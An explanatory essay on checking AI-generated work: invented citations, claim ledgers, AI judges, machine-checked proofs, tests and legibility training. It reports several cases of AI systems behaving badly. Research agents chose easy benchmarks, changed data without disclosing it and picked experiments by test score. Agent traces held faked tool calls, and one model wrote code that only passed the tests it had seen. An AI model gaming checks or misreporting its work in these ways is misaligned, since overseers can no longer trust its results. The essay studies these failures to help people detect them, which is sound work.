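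Dividing the number of invented references from 2025 by Yin's total of 111 million references gives 0.13%, or about one in 750. The true share for 2025 must be higher, because the total also includes references from other years. Even so, the great majority of references are to real works.

Peer review does not catch every invented reference. In January 2026 GPTZero reported finding about 100 of them in 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Roughly 50 papers, or about 1%, contained at least one. If each paper had 40 references, about one reference in 2,000 would be invented, so readers comparing studies have to check whether a rate is per paper or per reference. Yin similarly found that journals and preprint servers catch only a fraction of invented references.

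The invented references in Yin's data were more common in fields that adopted AI quickly, in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, and among small teams of early-career researchers. These patterns make AI the likely cause of the increase, but they don't prove that AI invented the references in any particular paper. The invented works were also disproportionately credited to prominent scholars and to men. A famous name may help a false reference get past reviewers, who won't be surprised to see another paper by someone they know works on the subject.

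Errors in references are much older than language models. Nature reports that people have long misspelled names, given the wrong year or cited papers for claims that aren't in them. Publishers told the magazine that both fabricated and inaccurate citations are now increasing in the papers they receive. Counting every reference that can't be matched to a real work as fabricated would therefore include some ordinary typing errors, which is one reason to prefer a conservative estimate like Yin's.

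Late in 2026, headlines began to suggest that the problem was over. The claim appears to come from *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2 November 2026), which tested whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still held for 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from a 2023 study in which researchers asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited were fake. Given the same requests, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did.

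The claim became stronger as it spread. On 24 November a Russian news site reported the study under a headline stating that AI models no longer invent references (Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*). The article said only that invented references had almost gone from the newest models. Four days later, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly list of news about scientific publishing, said such references "may be a thing of the past". The dates suggest it was referring to the same study, but it may have had another source.

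Queen and Zou's definition of an "expired" finding allows for more errors than the headlines suggest. They call a finding expired once the trend across newer models falls to a fifth of the original effect or less. For fake citations, the original figure was 55%, so the finding could count as expired with 11% of references, or about one in nine, still invented. The best models do far better than that, but people also use older, smaller and free ones. The researchers also found that models still sometimes invent the names of software packages and still make things up about obscure subjects, though both faults have weakened.

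Invented references already in print remain there when models stop inventing new ones. Papers take months or years to appear, and researchers often copy references from earlier papers without opening the cited works. A work invented in 2024 can therefore gain new citations from people who don't check it, and even from models that no longer invent references themselves. The number of false references in published research could keep rising for some time after models stop inventing them.

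The test also doesn't cover unsupported citations or misattributed numbers like those that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in AI-written papers. Both would pass if the only check were whether the source exists.

### What a list of caught cases can show

Charlotin's database shows that invented citations regularly reach courts, that both lawyers and people without legal training submit them, and that several layers of review can miss them. It can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain one. That would require knowing how many filings were prepared with AI and how many invented citations went unnoticed. The known cases came to light because an opponent or a judge checked the citations, which a weak opponent may not do.

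Without those numbers, even the direction of the count can mislead. Suppose that 1,000 filings in one quarter contain an invented case and that courts notice and discuss 40% of them, adding 400 entries to the database. If the number of such filings then rises to 1,500 but courts discuss only 25%, perhaps because they have tired of the subject, the database will gain 375. The count would fall although the problem had grown by half. The count could also rise while errors fell, if courts started checking every citation. Charlotin's explanation for the recent decline, that models have improved, is more plausible because Queen and Zou tested models directly and found that they had improved.

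Invented citations also attract attention out of proportion to their share of bad reasoning, because they are easy to prove. Someone with no legal training can search for a case and find that it does not exist. To show that a real case does not support a claim, a reader has to understand the case. A weak argument built on real, correctly described cases is even harder to expose, since competent lawyers may disagree about whether it is weak.

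Better models will therefore reduce the number of filings caught with errors faster than they reduce the number of bad filings. Suppose lawyers file 100 briefs without checking them. With an older model, 30 of the briefs cite an invented case and another 20 misuse a real one. Looking up whether each case exists exposes 30 of the 50 flawed briefs, or 60%. With a newer model, only 3 briefs cite an invented case and another 20 misuse a real one, so the same check exposes 3 of 23, or 13%. The newer model produces fewer than half as many flawed briefs, but the check still misses all 20 that misuse real cases.

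The older model's invented cases were accidentally useful because they were a sign that nobody had read the sources, which led judges to examine the rest of the filing. A lawyer who uses a better model and reads nothing will seldom leave that sign. The lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* achieved much the same effect by hand when they deleted the fake cases and left the statements of law in place. The court called this a cover-up, but it knew what to look for only because it had seen the earlier version.

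## Linking claims to sources, logs and data

Business reports, like court filings, can cite real sources that don't support their claims. Suppose an AI writes in a report on a furniture maker that "revenue rose 12% last year", cites the company's annual report, and concludes that the company can afford a second factory. Someone who wants to rely on that conclusion needs to answer four questions, and software helps less with each successive one.

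| Question | What software can do | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Try the link or search for the title | Whether a poor match is an invention or a typing error |
| Does it contain the figure? | Search for the words and redo the arithmetic | Which numbers to compare |
| Does the figure mean what the sentence says? | Give a provisional verdict, using an AI judge | Whether the period, scope and definition match |
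| Does the conclusion follow? | List the claims it depends on | Whether those claims are enough |

### Does the source exist?

Software can check a reference to a company document or web page by trying the link. Reference checkers look up books and papers in scholarly databases and compare the results with the reference. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes an open-source tool that searches several databases. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares five checkers, ranging from basic existence checks to tools that also match authors, years and other details. These details matter because an invented reference may use a real title or identification number.

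Failing to find a work is weak evidence that someone invented it. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) looked up 904 references in computing education papers and found no matching title for 239. It then searched for these by hand, and called a reference invented only if repeated searches failed and it contained demonstrably false details. An audit of *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for reference checkers, found 52 real papers labelled as invented.

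Tests of citation checkers can easily overlook false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker tested only on 100 citations already known to be fake, so the test can't show how many real ones it would flag. One checker in *HALLMARK* caught 82% of invented references and wrongly flagged 5% of real ones, but its developers built it alongside the benchmark, so these figures may be too favorable.

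The chance that a flag is right also depends on how common invented references are. Yin's conservative figures for research papers imply that about one in 750 references is invented. Among 75,000 references at that rate, the *HALLMARK* checker would catch 82 of the 100 invented ones and wrongly flag about 3,800 real ones. However, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) found in *ScientistOne* that up to 21% of the references in one AI research system's papers were invented. At that rate, about four in five flags would be right.

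### Does it contain the figure?

The simplest check is an exact text match, in which software searches the source for the words the report quotes. Debate experiments on QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used, included this check. Two debaters argued for different answers to a judge who had not read the story, and software marked a quotation as verified only if the same words appeared in the story. A check like this would have exposed the invented quotations in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

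Finding a match in a source is better evidence for a sentence than for a number, because the same number can refer to something else. If the claim is that revenue rose 12%, the annual report might contain "12%" only as the rise in the dividend. In the AI-written papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined, most of the unsupported numbers would have passed a check that only searched the files for each number. Sometimes the source doesn't contain the figure at all and it has to be calculated. If the accounts give revenue of €50 million and then €56 million, software can calculate the 12% rise, but only after someone has decided that those are the right two numbers.

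An accurate quotation can still mislead, because matching it against the source checks only the words the writer chose. Suppose a company writes in its annual report, "Revenue rose 12%, including €7 million from the business we bought in March", and the AI quotes only "Revenue rose 12%" in its report. The quotation matches the source, but without the purchase, revenue would have fallen from €50 million to €49 million. A writer can also quote accurately from the only positive paragraph in a negative document.

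Unlike a debate, a report has no opponent who can quote the missing words. Showing readers the text around each quotation would expose the omission in this case, but it would not reveal a warning that appears 40 pages later. If a developer trains a model for approval and blocks only invented quotations, the model could still gain approval by quoting real text selectively.

### Does the figure mean what the sentence says?

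To decide whether a passage supports a claim, someone has to compare their meanings. A 12% figure in the passage, for example, might cover only one division or half a year. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, gives an AI judge strict instructions for this comparison. The judge must preserve dates, scale, denominators and conditions, and must count a source that supports only part of a claim as partial support. It must not treat a page that failed to load as a contradiction. The judge also decides separately whether the claim is true, so that another source can't make up for a bad citation.

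Many citations in AI-written research reports fail this kind of test. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. Software extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The results for five of the models are below.

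| Model | Links that worked | Pages on topic | Claims supported by the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Someone who clicked a link and glanced at the page would usually find nothing wrong. When the researchers let the models search more, raising the limit from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and the pages stayed on topic. Newer models have since replaced these, so current rates may be better.

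The judge may also have been too strict. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI judges on a long report in which they had altered about 60% of the claims. One altered claim called a Taylor series a finite sum and cited a textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The judges rejected roughly 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all reversals of meaning, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of good citations. The more expensive judges were not reliably better, although the most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

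The published scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini, which rejected 18% of good citations, accepted about 14% of bad ones. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of good citations and accepted about 2% of bad ones. If Onweller's judge made errors at the same rates as GPT-5.4-mini, a score of 48% would mean that about half of the citations were good. If its error rates matched GPT-OSS-120B's, the same score would mean that about 90% were good.

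The true figure is probably nearer the lower end. Onweller and colleagues compared 50–100 of their judge's verdicts with their own, which should have exposed a judge that rejected nearly half of all good citations. Leung's test report is also evidence for a lower figure. About 40% of its claims were unaltered, but only 18% of its citations supported their claims, according to human-reviewed labels. More than half of the citations for unaltered claims therefore seem to have failed too. However, the report is a single document, and its makers designed it to be difficult.

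Anyone using such a judge has to choose between missed errors and extra reading. Suppose a report has 100 citations and half are good. A judge like GPT-OSS-120B would accept about 28, only one of them bad, and leave 72 for a person to read. A judge like GPT-5.4-mini would leave 52 but accept 7 bad ones. Developers also use these judges to reward models in training, and Leung and colleagues warn that a very strict judge could teach a model to hedge or to cite less.

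Ben Avraham and colleagues showed that a well-cited report can still be wrong, using false claims that matched their sources. Conversely, of the three open-source research agents they compared, the one with the highest score for factual accuracy (58 out of 100) scored under 5 for its citations, mainly because it rarely cited anything. Its readers would have had to find their own sources to tell its right claims from its wrong ones.

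### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if revenue did rise 12%, the furniture maker may be unable to afford a factory. That depends on its profits, cash and debts, and on the factory's cost. The recommendation isn't in the annual report, so checking it against the report can't settle whether the company can afford the factory.

Meng and colleagues say that a conclusion should trace back to the claims that support it. Software can require the writer to list those claims. If the case for a factory rests on revenue alone, a reader can spot the gap at once. But judging whether a longer list is enough takes knowledge of the business.

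### Failures that a finished paper can hide

A claim about a new experiment has no published source to look up, so the evidence for it is the code and the logs. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) measured how much seeing them helps an auditor. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Each system had to develop a method for deciding whether a row of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule. The researchers invented this puzzle, so the models could not have memorised it in training.

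The researchers suspected four failures, one of which was that the systems chose easy benchmarks. To test this, they gave the systems 20 versions of the puzzle and asked for four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of its selections, whatever their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest group 18% of the time without earlier results, but 47% of the time when it had results that revealed which versions were easy.

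The second suspicion was that the systems used test answers during training, which makes a method look better than it is. The researchers made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so a method that had not trained on them should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. They found no evidence that either system had used the test answers. But *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that The AI Scientist v2 cut down the data or made up its own in 5 of 20 runs. All five scores exceeded the expected maximum, three of them reaching 100%, and some of the system's papers did not disclose the change. Agent Laboratory also changed the data in 2 of 20 runs and disclosed neither change.

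Given two equally valid scores, neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 consistently reported only the more flattering one, but their choices were arbitrary. When the instructions listed one particular score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither score in 16 of 40 runs.

The clearest failure was using test scores to choose which experiment to report. Researchers should use test data to measure a method after they have chosen it. If someone tries five equally good methods whose test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score overstates performance by about 2.3 points on average. The researchers showed each system five experiments, then reversed the order of their test scores and left everything else the same. Agent Laboratory chose the experiment with the best training results in 78.5%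 of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training results before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of trials afterward. Readers of the system's paper would see one good score and wouldn't know about the other four experiments.

Luo and colleagues then gave an AI auditor written rules for detecting each of these faults, as well as undisclosed changes to the data. Half of its cases contained the fault, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time with the paper alone and 81.5% with the paper, logs and code. Judging by the published scores, it caught about a third of the faults from the paper alone and nearly four fifths with the logs and code. Its false alarms fell from about 26% of sound cases to 16%.

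The auditor would probably do worse in practice. It had rules written for each fault, and Luo and colleagues had planted some of the faults. In the earlier version of the study, logs and code raised its accuracy more on the two planted faults (by 24.5 and 34.5 points) than on the two that arose naturally (by 15 and 16.5 points). Faults may also be less common in practice than in the test. If 20 of 100 papers had a particular fault, the auditor would catch about 16 of them and wrongly flag about 13 of the other 80.

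An auditor with only the paper did little better than chance. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with any AI-generated paper.

### Claim ledgers

Logs are long, and most of their lines are irrelevant to any one claim. A claim ledger links each claim to the particular action or file behind it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a design in which an entry can record the field the system read, the field's value and the comparison the system made. An entry for the furniture maker might look like this.

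| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Revenue rose 12% last year |
| Source | Annual report, income statement |
| Values read | €50 million and €56 million |
| Calculation | 56 / 50 − 1 = 12% |
| Result of check | Arithmetic correct; effect of purchases not checked |

The design keeps the result of the check separate from the claim and its evidence, so a later reviewer can overturn the result without changing the earlier record.

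Ledgers can also stop a claim from becoming stronger than its evidence as the writer revises it. *ResearchLoop* (2026) assigns each claim to a class and specifies the evidence that the class requires. A claim without that evidence can appear only as something weaker, such as a hypothesis or a plan. For example, showing that a system stores file records is not enough to support a claim that those records improve research. *Paper Pilot* (2026) allows findings supplied by the user, but labels them as the user's unless they connect to files that someone can inspect.

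Other ledgers record which claims depend on which others. Suppose the case for the factory needs both the revenue figure and a cash figure, and someone rejects the cash figure. Under the rules in *AutoResearch* (2026), the software would block the recommendation rather than let it stand on revenue alone.

Most of these are designs, with little evidence yet that they reduce errors. Meng and colleagues at Google offer some evidence from their system, ScientistOne, which tags every claim in its outline with a log line, score file or reference. Ordinary software checks that each item exists and that the scores match, and an AI critic looks for contradictions and overclaims. The system then writes the paper and checks it again, because rewording can change a claim. The researchers audited 15 papers from ScientistOne and 15 from each of four other systems.

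| Check | ScientistOne | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references | 0 of 337 | Up to 21% |
| Papers whose score matched a rerun | 12 of 12 | As low as 42% |
| Papers whose method matched the code | 14 of 15 | 20–80% |

The same team designed both ScientistOne and the audit, so ScientistOne had an advantage on these checks. The best of the other systems described its code correctly in 12 of 15 papers, only two fewer than ScientistOne. The audit also did not test whether the papers' conclusions followed from their results. ScientistOne removes the tags from the final paper, so although the text has passed more checks, readers can't repeat them from the paper itself.

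### Records that others can replay

Some research records also keep what another person needs to rerun the work. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a format that stores each claim with its conditions and what would disprove it, and links it to code and results. Labels separate what a person supplied, what a model proposed and what the software ran. A tool called ARATest adds a check that a computer can run. For the revenue claim, the check could reread the two figures and fail unless growth was between 11.5% and 12.5%. A person still has to confirm that the check tests the claim and not something easier.

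*XScientist* (Jixiang Luo, 2026) proposes a record modelled on the software programmers use to track changes. Each entry has a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone alters the entry, the hash no longer matches. Corrections are new entries that point to the old ones, and failed experiments stay in the record, so a reader could see how many experiments a system ran before it chose one to report.

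A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but the file may have been wrong from the start. Rerunning a flawed analysis usually gives the same flawed answer. Statements linked to evidence can also be wrong. *XScientist* cites an expert review of Kosmos, a research system that links its statements to papers or to its own analyses. The experts judged 79.4% of 102 statements accurate.

### Who writes the log

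A log written by the model doesn't independently confirm the model's report, because a model that claims to have checked the accounts without opening them can also write a log entry that agrees. The software that runs the model's tools can record which files the model opened, when it opened them, and what text it received, whether or not the model reports this. Tools such as FaithDetector, which compares coding agents' reports with their traces, depend on such records.

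The model can still help build a ledger. In ScientistOne, it proposes which log line supports a claim, and software checks that line. But the model must not be able to create or edit the line, so the log must be stored where the agent has no write access. METR found faked tool calls in the traces of OpenAI's agents, so fabrication is a practical concern.

People can alter logs too. XScientist prevents overwriting only when changes go through its own commands, and anyone with direct access to the storage can bypass them. When Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah planted faults in existing projects, they edited the logs to match the altered code. A dishonest researcher could also edit logs to hide a fault.

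Software records only what passes through it. If a user pastes a sales figure into the conversation, the log will contain the figure but not where the user got it. *XScientist* likewise can't recover an experiment that nobody recorded.

### Time, privacy and unread evidence

Checking sources takes time that reviewers may not have. If a report has 40 cited claims and each takes three minutes to check, the whole set takes two hours. Checking 10 at random takes half an hour. If 4 of the 40 are wrong, that gives a 70% chance of finding at least one of them. A reviewer with a ledger can do better by starting with the claims that the conclusion depends on.

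*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) treats review as a capacity problem. If *V* documents arrive and each takes *L* hours to review properly, reviewers need *V* × *L* hours. If that total grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays when they fall behind by only 2.6 years. A tool that halves the time per document has the same effect. The growth rate is only an example, but Naito also cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

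Overloaded reviewers may then make the problem worse. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which overworked reviewers rely on surface signs of quality, which encourages authors to produce more work that merely looks good. Making claims easier to check can break this cycle, which is a reason to keep ledgers even when they slow down the writing.

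Logs can also expose private information. To find one revenue figure, an agent might open payroll files and client contracts, and the log might contain both. The company could release only the lines that support each claim, but whoever selects them could leave out lines that weaken it. It could instead publish a hash of the full log with the report and later show the log to an auditor in confidence. The auditor could use the hash to check that the log hadn't changed, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

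Attaching evidence to a claim may do harm if nobody reads it. In the experiments on attached sources, people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. A long appendix of logs could reassure readers in the same way. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah suggest having AI auditors read the logs, but AI auditors also make mistakes.

A ledger that blocks unsupported claims before publication works even if no reader opens it, as long as software or an AI judge can detect the fault. It would stop a report that cited a document that doesn't exist or got the percentage wrong. It would stop the shortened quotation about revenue only if an AI judge noticed the business that the company bought in March.

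## Machine-checked proofs, tests and readable reasoning

A claim ledger can tie a report's figures to their sources, but a person or an AI judge still has to decide whether the conclusion follows. In mathematics, and for some properties of software, a computer can check that step too. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs, with a program that checks every step of each proof. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, the mathematician Taylor (2026) writes that recent AI models let mathematicians verify their own papers in Lean. Mathematicians can build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

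### A very small proof

This is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof.

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The text before `:=` is the statement that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for all natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The text after it is the proof, which here only cites a fact that Lean has already checked. If the statement were *a* − *b* = *b* − *a*, Lean would reject every attempted proof because the statement is false, however fluent the comments or tidy the layout.

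de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk by the language's creator, explains that a small core program, the kernel, does the final checking. A reader therefore has to trust the kernel but not the AI model that wrote the proof. Kernels can have faults too, and Lean's developers reported one in August 2026 that could have let a false proof through. De Moura notes that people can export a proof and check it with separate software, which makes it less likely that a fault in one program goes unnoticed.

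A proof can also leave out the hard part by assuming it. In Lean, an axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof, so an AI model could declare a difficult step an axiom and prove everything else. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, but someone has to review the list. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the axioms behind a Lean verification of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The announcement of that verification had listed several unusual assumptions, including that the system's memory is consistent and that certain lookup tables are correct.

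### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Even with a sound kernel and no extra axioms, Lean establishes only the formal statement. A person has to decide whether that statement matches the claim made in prose. Suppose an AI claims to have proved that a furniture maker can never make a loss, and attaches this theorem.

```
theorem no_loss (revenue cost : Nat) : 0 ≤ revenue - cost := Nat.zero_le _
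```

Lean accepts the proof because natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero and 50 − 56 is 0. The theorem is true, but it doesn't show whether the company loses money. If the writer had used integers, which can be negative, the statement would have been false and Lean would have rejected any proof.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example of the opposite mistake. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version in the post looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it.

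If a misstatement makes a theorem false, the error is noticeable because no proof passes the checker. A misstatement that makes the theorem too easy to prove, as in the furniture example, is more dangerous because the checker can accept its proof. If a developer rewarded a model for accepted proofs and also let it write the statements, training could favour easy misstatements, just as training on hurried approval can favour invented quotations.

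An expert can read a two-line statement quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file that states the theorem depends on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully.

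He considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right. That makes sense for accidental slips, since a wrong definition of one group would probably make the whole classification false. The proof is weaker evidence against slips that make a theorem easier to prove. A reviewer could look for such slips by asking for proofs of simple known facts from the same definitions, such as the number of elements in each group.

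### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

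About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Xena reports that the three withdrawn ones did not. If the model had written complete Lean proofs of their main theorems, Lean would have rejected the faulty step. Still, the withdrawals are only weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable. All three came from one error, and more than half the papers had no code, so that error would probably have turned up in a paper without code even if code made no difference. The better reason to trust a formally proved result is that Lean rejects invalid steps.

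OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch, the company said the changes included repairs to proofs and corrections to the statements of theorems. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expected people to find more errors.

Lean code attached to a paper does not always prove the paper's main result. Buzzard found that the code didn't even state the main theorem for about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems in the release that came with code. One paper presents an argument for Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume the whole paper was checked.

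Someone also has to run the code. Buzzard wrote in November that nobody had yet systematically run all the necessary tests for this release, though he had no reason to expect any to fail. Running the code can require a powerful computer. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's formalisation of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines of Lean, and he could check it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

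A smaller release in August had been easier to check. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports results for which the model formalised every argument in Lean. To confirm that the problems are solved, a reader can compare the formal statements with the original problems and have Lean check the proofs. The written papers run to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. People prepared them with the model's help before it wrote the Lean proofs, so the text could contain errors that the formal proofs do not.

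### What the software proofs cover

Programmers have long looked for faults in software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A small test program, called a harness, passes each input to the code under test. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem turned such tests into theorems. Claude then wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

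The proofs used Rocq, a proof checker that works on similar principles to Lean. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes their scope, which is narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests.

| | Covered by the proofs | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 test programs built from the libraries | Other ways of using the libraries |
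| Inputs | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Failures | Crashes, memory errors and failed built-in checks | Wrong results that no built-in check detects |
| Setting | Single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V chips, with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory | Programs with several threads, or compiled for other chips |

Claude also fixed some of the bugs it found. A proof about a corrected library gives no guarantee to someone still running the old version.

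*Pre-QED* (2026) describes the same approach under the name OSS-Verify. The value of such a proof depends on what the harness checks. Some harnesses compress a file, decompress it and check that the result matches the original. Proving that such a harness never fails proves that the library restores every file within the limits. If a harness checks only for crashes, the proof would also hold for a library that always returned the wrong file. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, but a reviewer can skip nearly all of it and read the harness and the theorem. *Pre-QED* adds that harnesses written for fuzzing may not be the best basis for proofs.

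Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people also use "formally verified" for much weaker results. A common method is to have an AI model write a simplified version of a program in Lean and prove things about that version. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss in *The proof is in the spec* how Claude Opus 5.5 did this for one of Anthropic's products, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that such a proof applies to the program only if the simplified version behaves the same way. Their company sells verification services and so has an interest in making this point, but it is correct. Anthropic and Theorem avoided part of the problem by proving theorems about the compiled programs.

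### Tests

A test is weaker evidence than a proof because it covers only the inputs that someone chose. One exercise in Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench*, a set of verification tasks for coding agents, includes a function that should add two numbers and a test that checks whether 1 and 2 give 3. A function that multiplied the numbers and added 1 would pass that test, but it would return 5 instead of 4 when given 2 and 2.

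In Lean, one could instead prove that the function returns *a* + *b* for every *a* and *b*, which rules out the faulty version. Lean would also accept a theorem stating only that it returns 3 for 1 and 2, but that theorem would be no better than the test.

More tests help, but they can't cover everything. There are about 18 billion billion possible pairs of 32-bit numbers, so 64 million tests would cover about one pair in 290 billion. Fuzzers improve on this by steering towards code they haven't reached. But an AI model that has learned which tests its program will face can write a program that handles those tests and little else, as happened in the coding experiment by Wen and colleagues.

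One advantage of tests over proofs is that they run the real program on a real machine. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for small programs that run inside the Linux operating system. Its developers proved how it behaves on every input, then ran it on about 64 million altered inputs without a crash or a memory leak. The proof assumed that the compiled code would behave as a mathematical model predicted, and the tests checked that assumption.

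Such assumptions sometimes fail. An AI agent ran more than 105 million tests on lean-zip, a file compression program with parts verified in Lean. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the software that the program needs to run.

### Training for readable solutions

Most work products can't be expressed as formal statements. Whether a furniture maker should build a second factory, for example, is not a theorem, so a reviewer has to follow an argument in ordinary language. Developers can try to make those arguments easier to check.

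Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using grade-school maths problems. They first found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as judging those of a less heavily trained model. The researchers then trained two models against each other in rounds.

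1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is right from examples marked right or wrong.
2. A much larger model, the prover, writes new solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for right answers that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong answers that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The researchers mark the new solutions and use them, including the sneaky ones, to train the next verifier.
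4. The prover trains against the new verifier, and the cycle repeats.

The sneaky role is meant to stop the verifier from relying on superficial signals. If the verifier starts to score confident wording higher, the sneaky prover will write confidently too, and the next verifier will learn that confidence doesn't predict correctness. The helpful prover then has to do something that wrong solutions can't easily copy, such as setting out each calculation so that the verifier can follow it.

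Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training used no human ratings. The helpful prover remained less accurate than a model trained for correctness alone, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so a developer would have to be sure of releasing only the helpful prover.

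The method also needs an answer key, because rewarding the sneaky role and training the verifier both required knowing which solutions were wrong. There may be no key for hard-to-check tasks, where readable reasoning would be most valuable.

Later work has changed parts of this design. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answer. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day let a weaker verifier exchange several messages with stronger provers, and tried this on checking code. The debate training by Kenton and colleagues is closely related, and its poor results with numbered steps are a reason not to rely on format.

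### Interactive displays

Changing how a solution is displayed takes fewer resources than retraining the model. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested different displays with 125 people who looked for errors in a model's reasoning. Some read the reasoning as ordinary text. Others used a display built by a language model, which presented the same reasoning as interactive text, code or a graph of connected steps.

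| Display | Error detection rate | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | About 60 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | About 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

Readers with the graph missed a little over half as many errors as readers with ordinary text, and took slightly less time. Most experiments on attached explanations found no comparable benefit, perhaps because those explanations gave readers more reasons to agree, while a graph makes it easier to see which steps depend on which. The displays also rearranged the reasoning, so the gain may have come from the arrangement rather than the interaction. A graph of a business argument could also look complete while leaving out a crucial step, and both people and AI reviewers find missing steps the hardest errors to notice.

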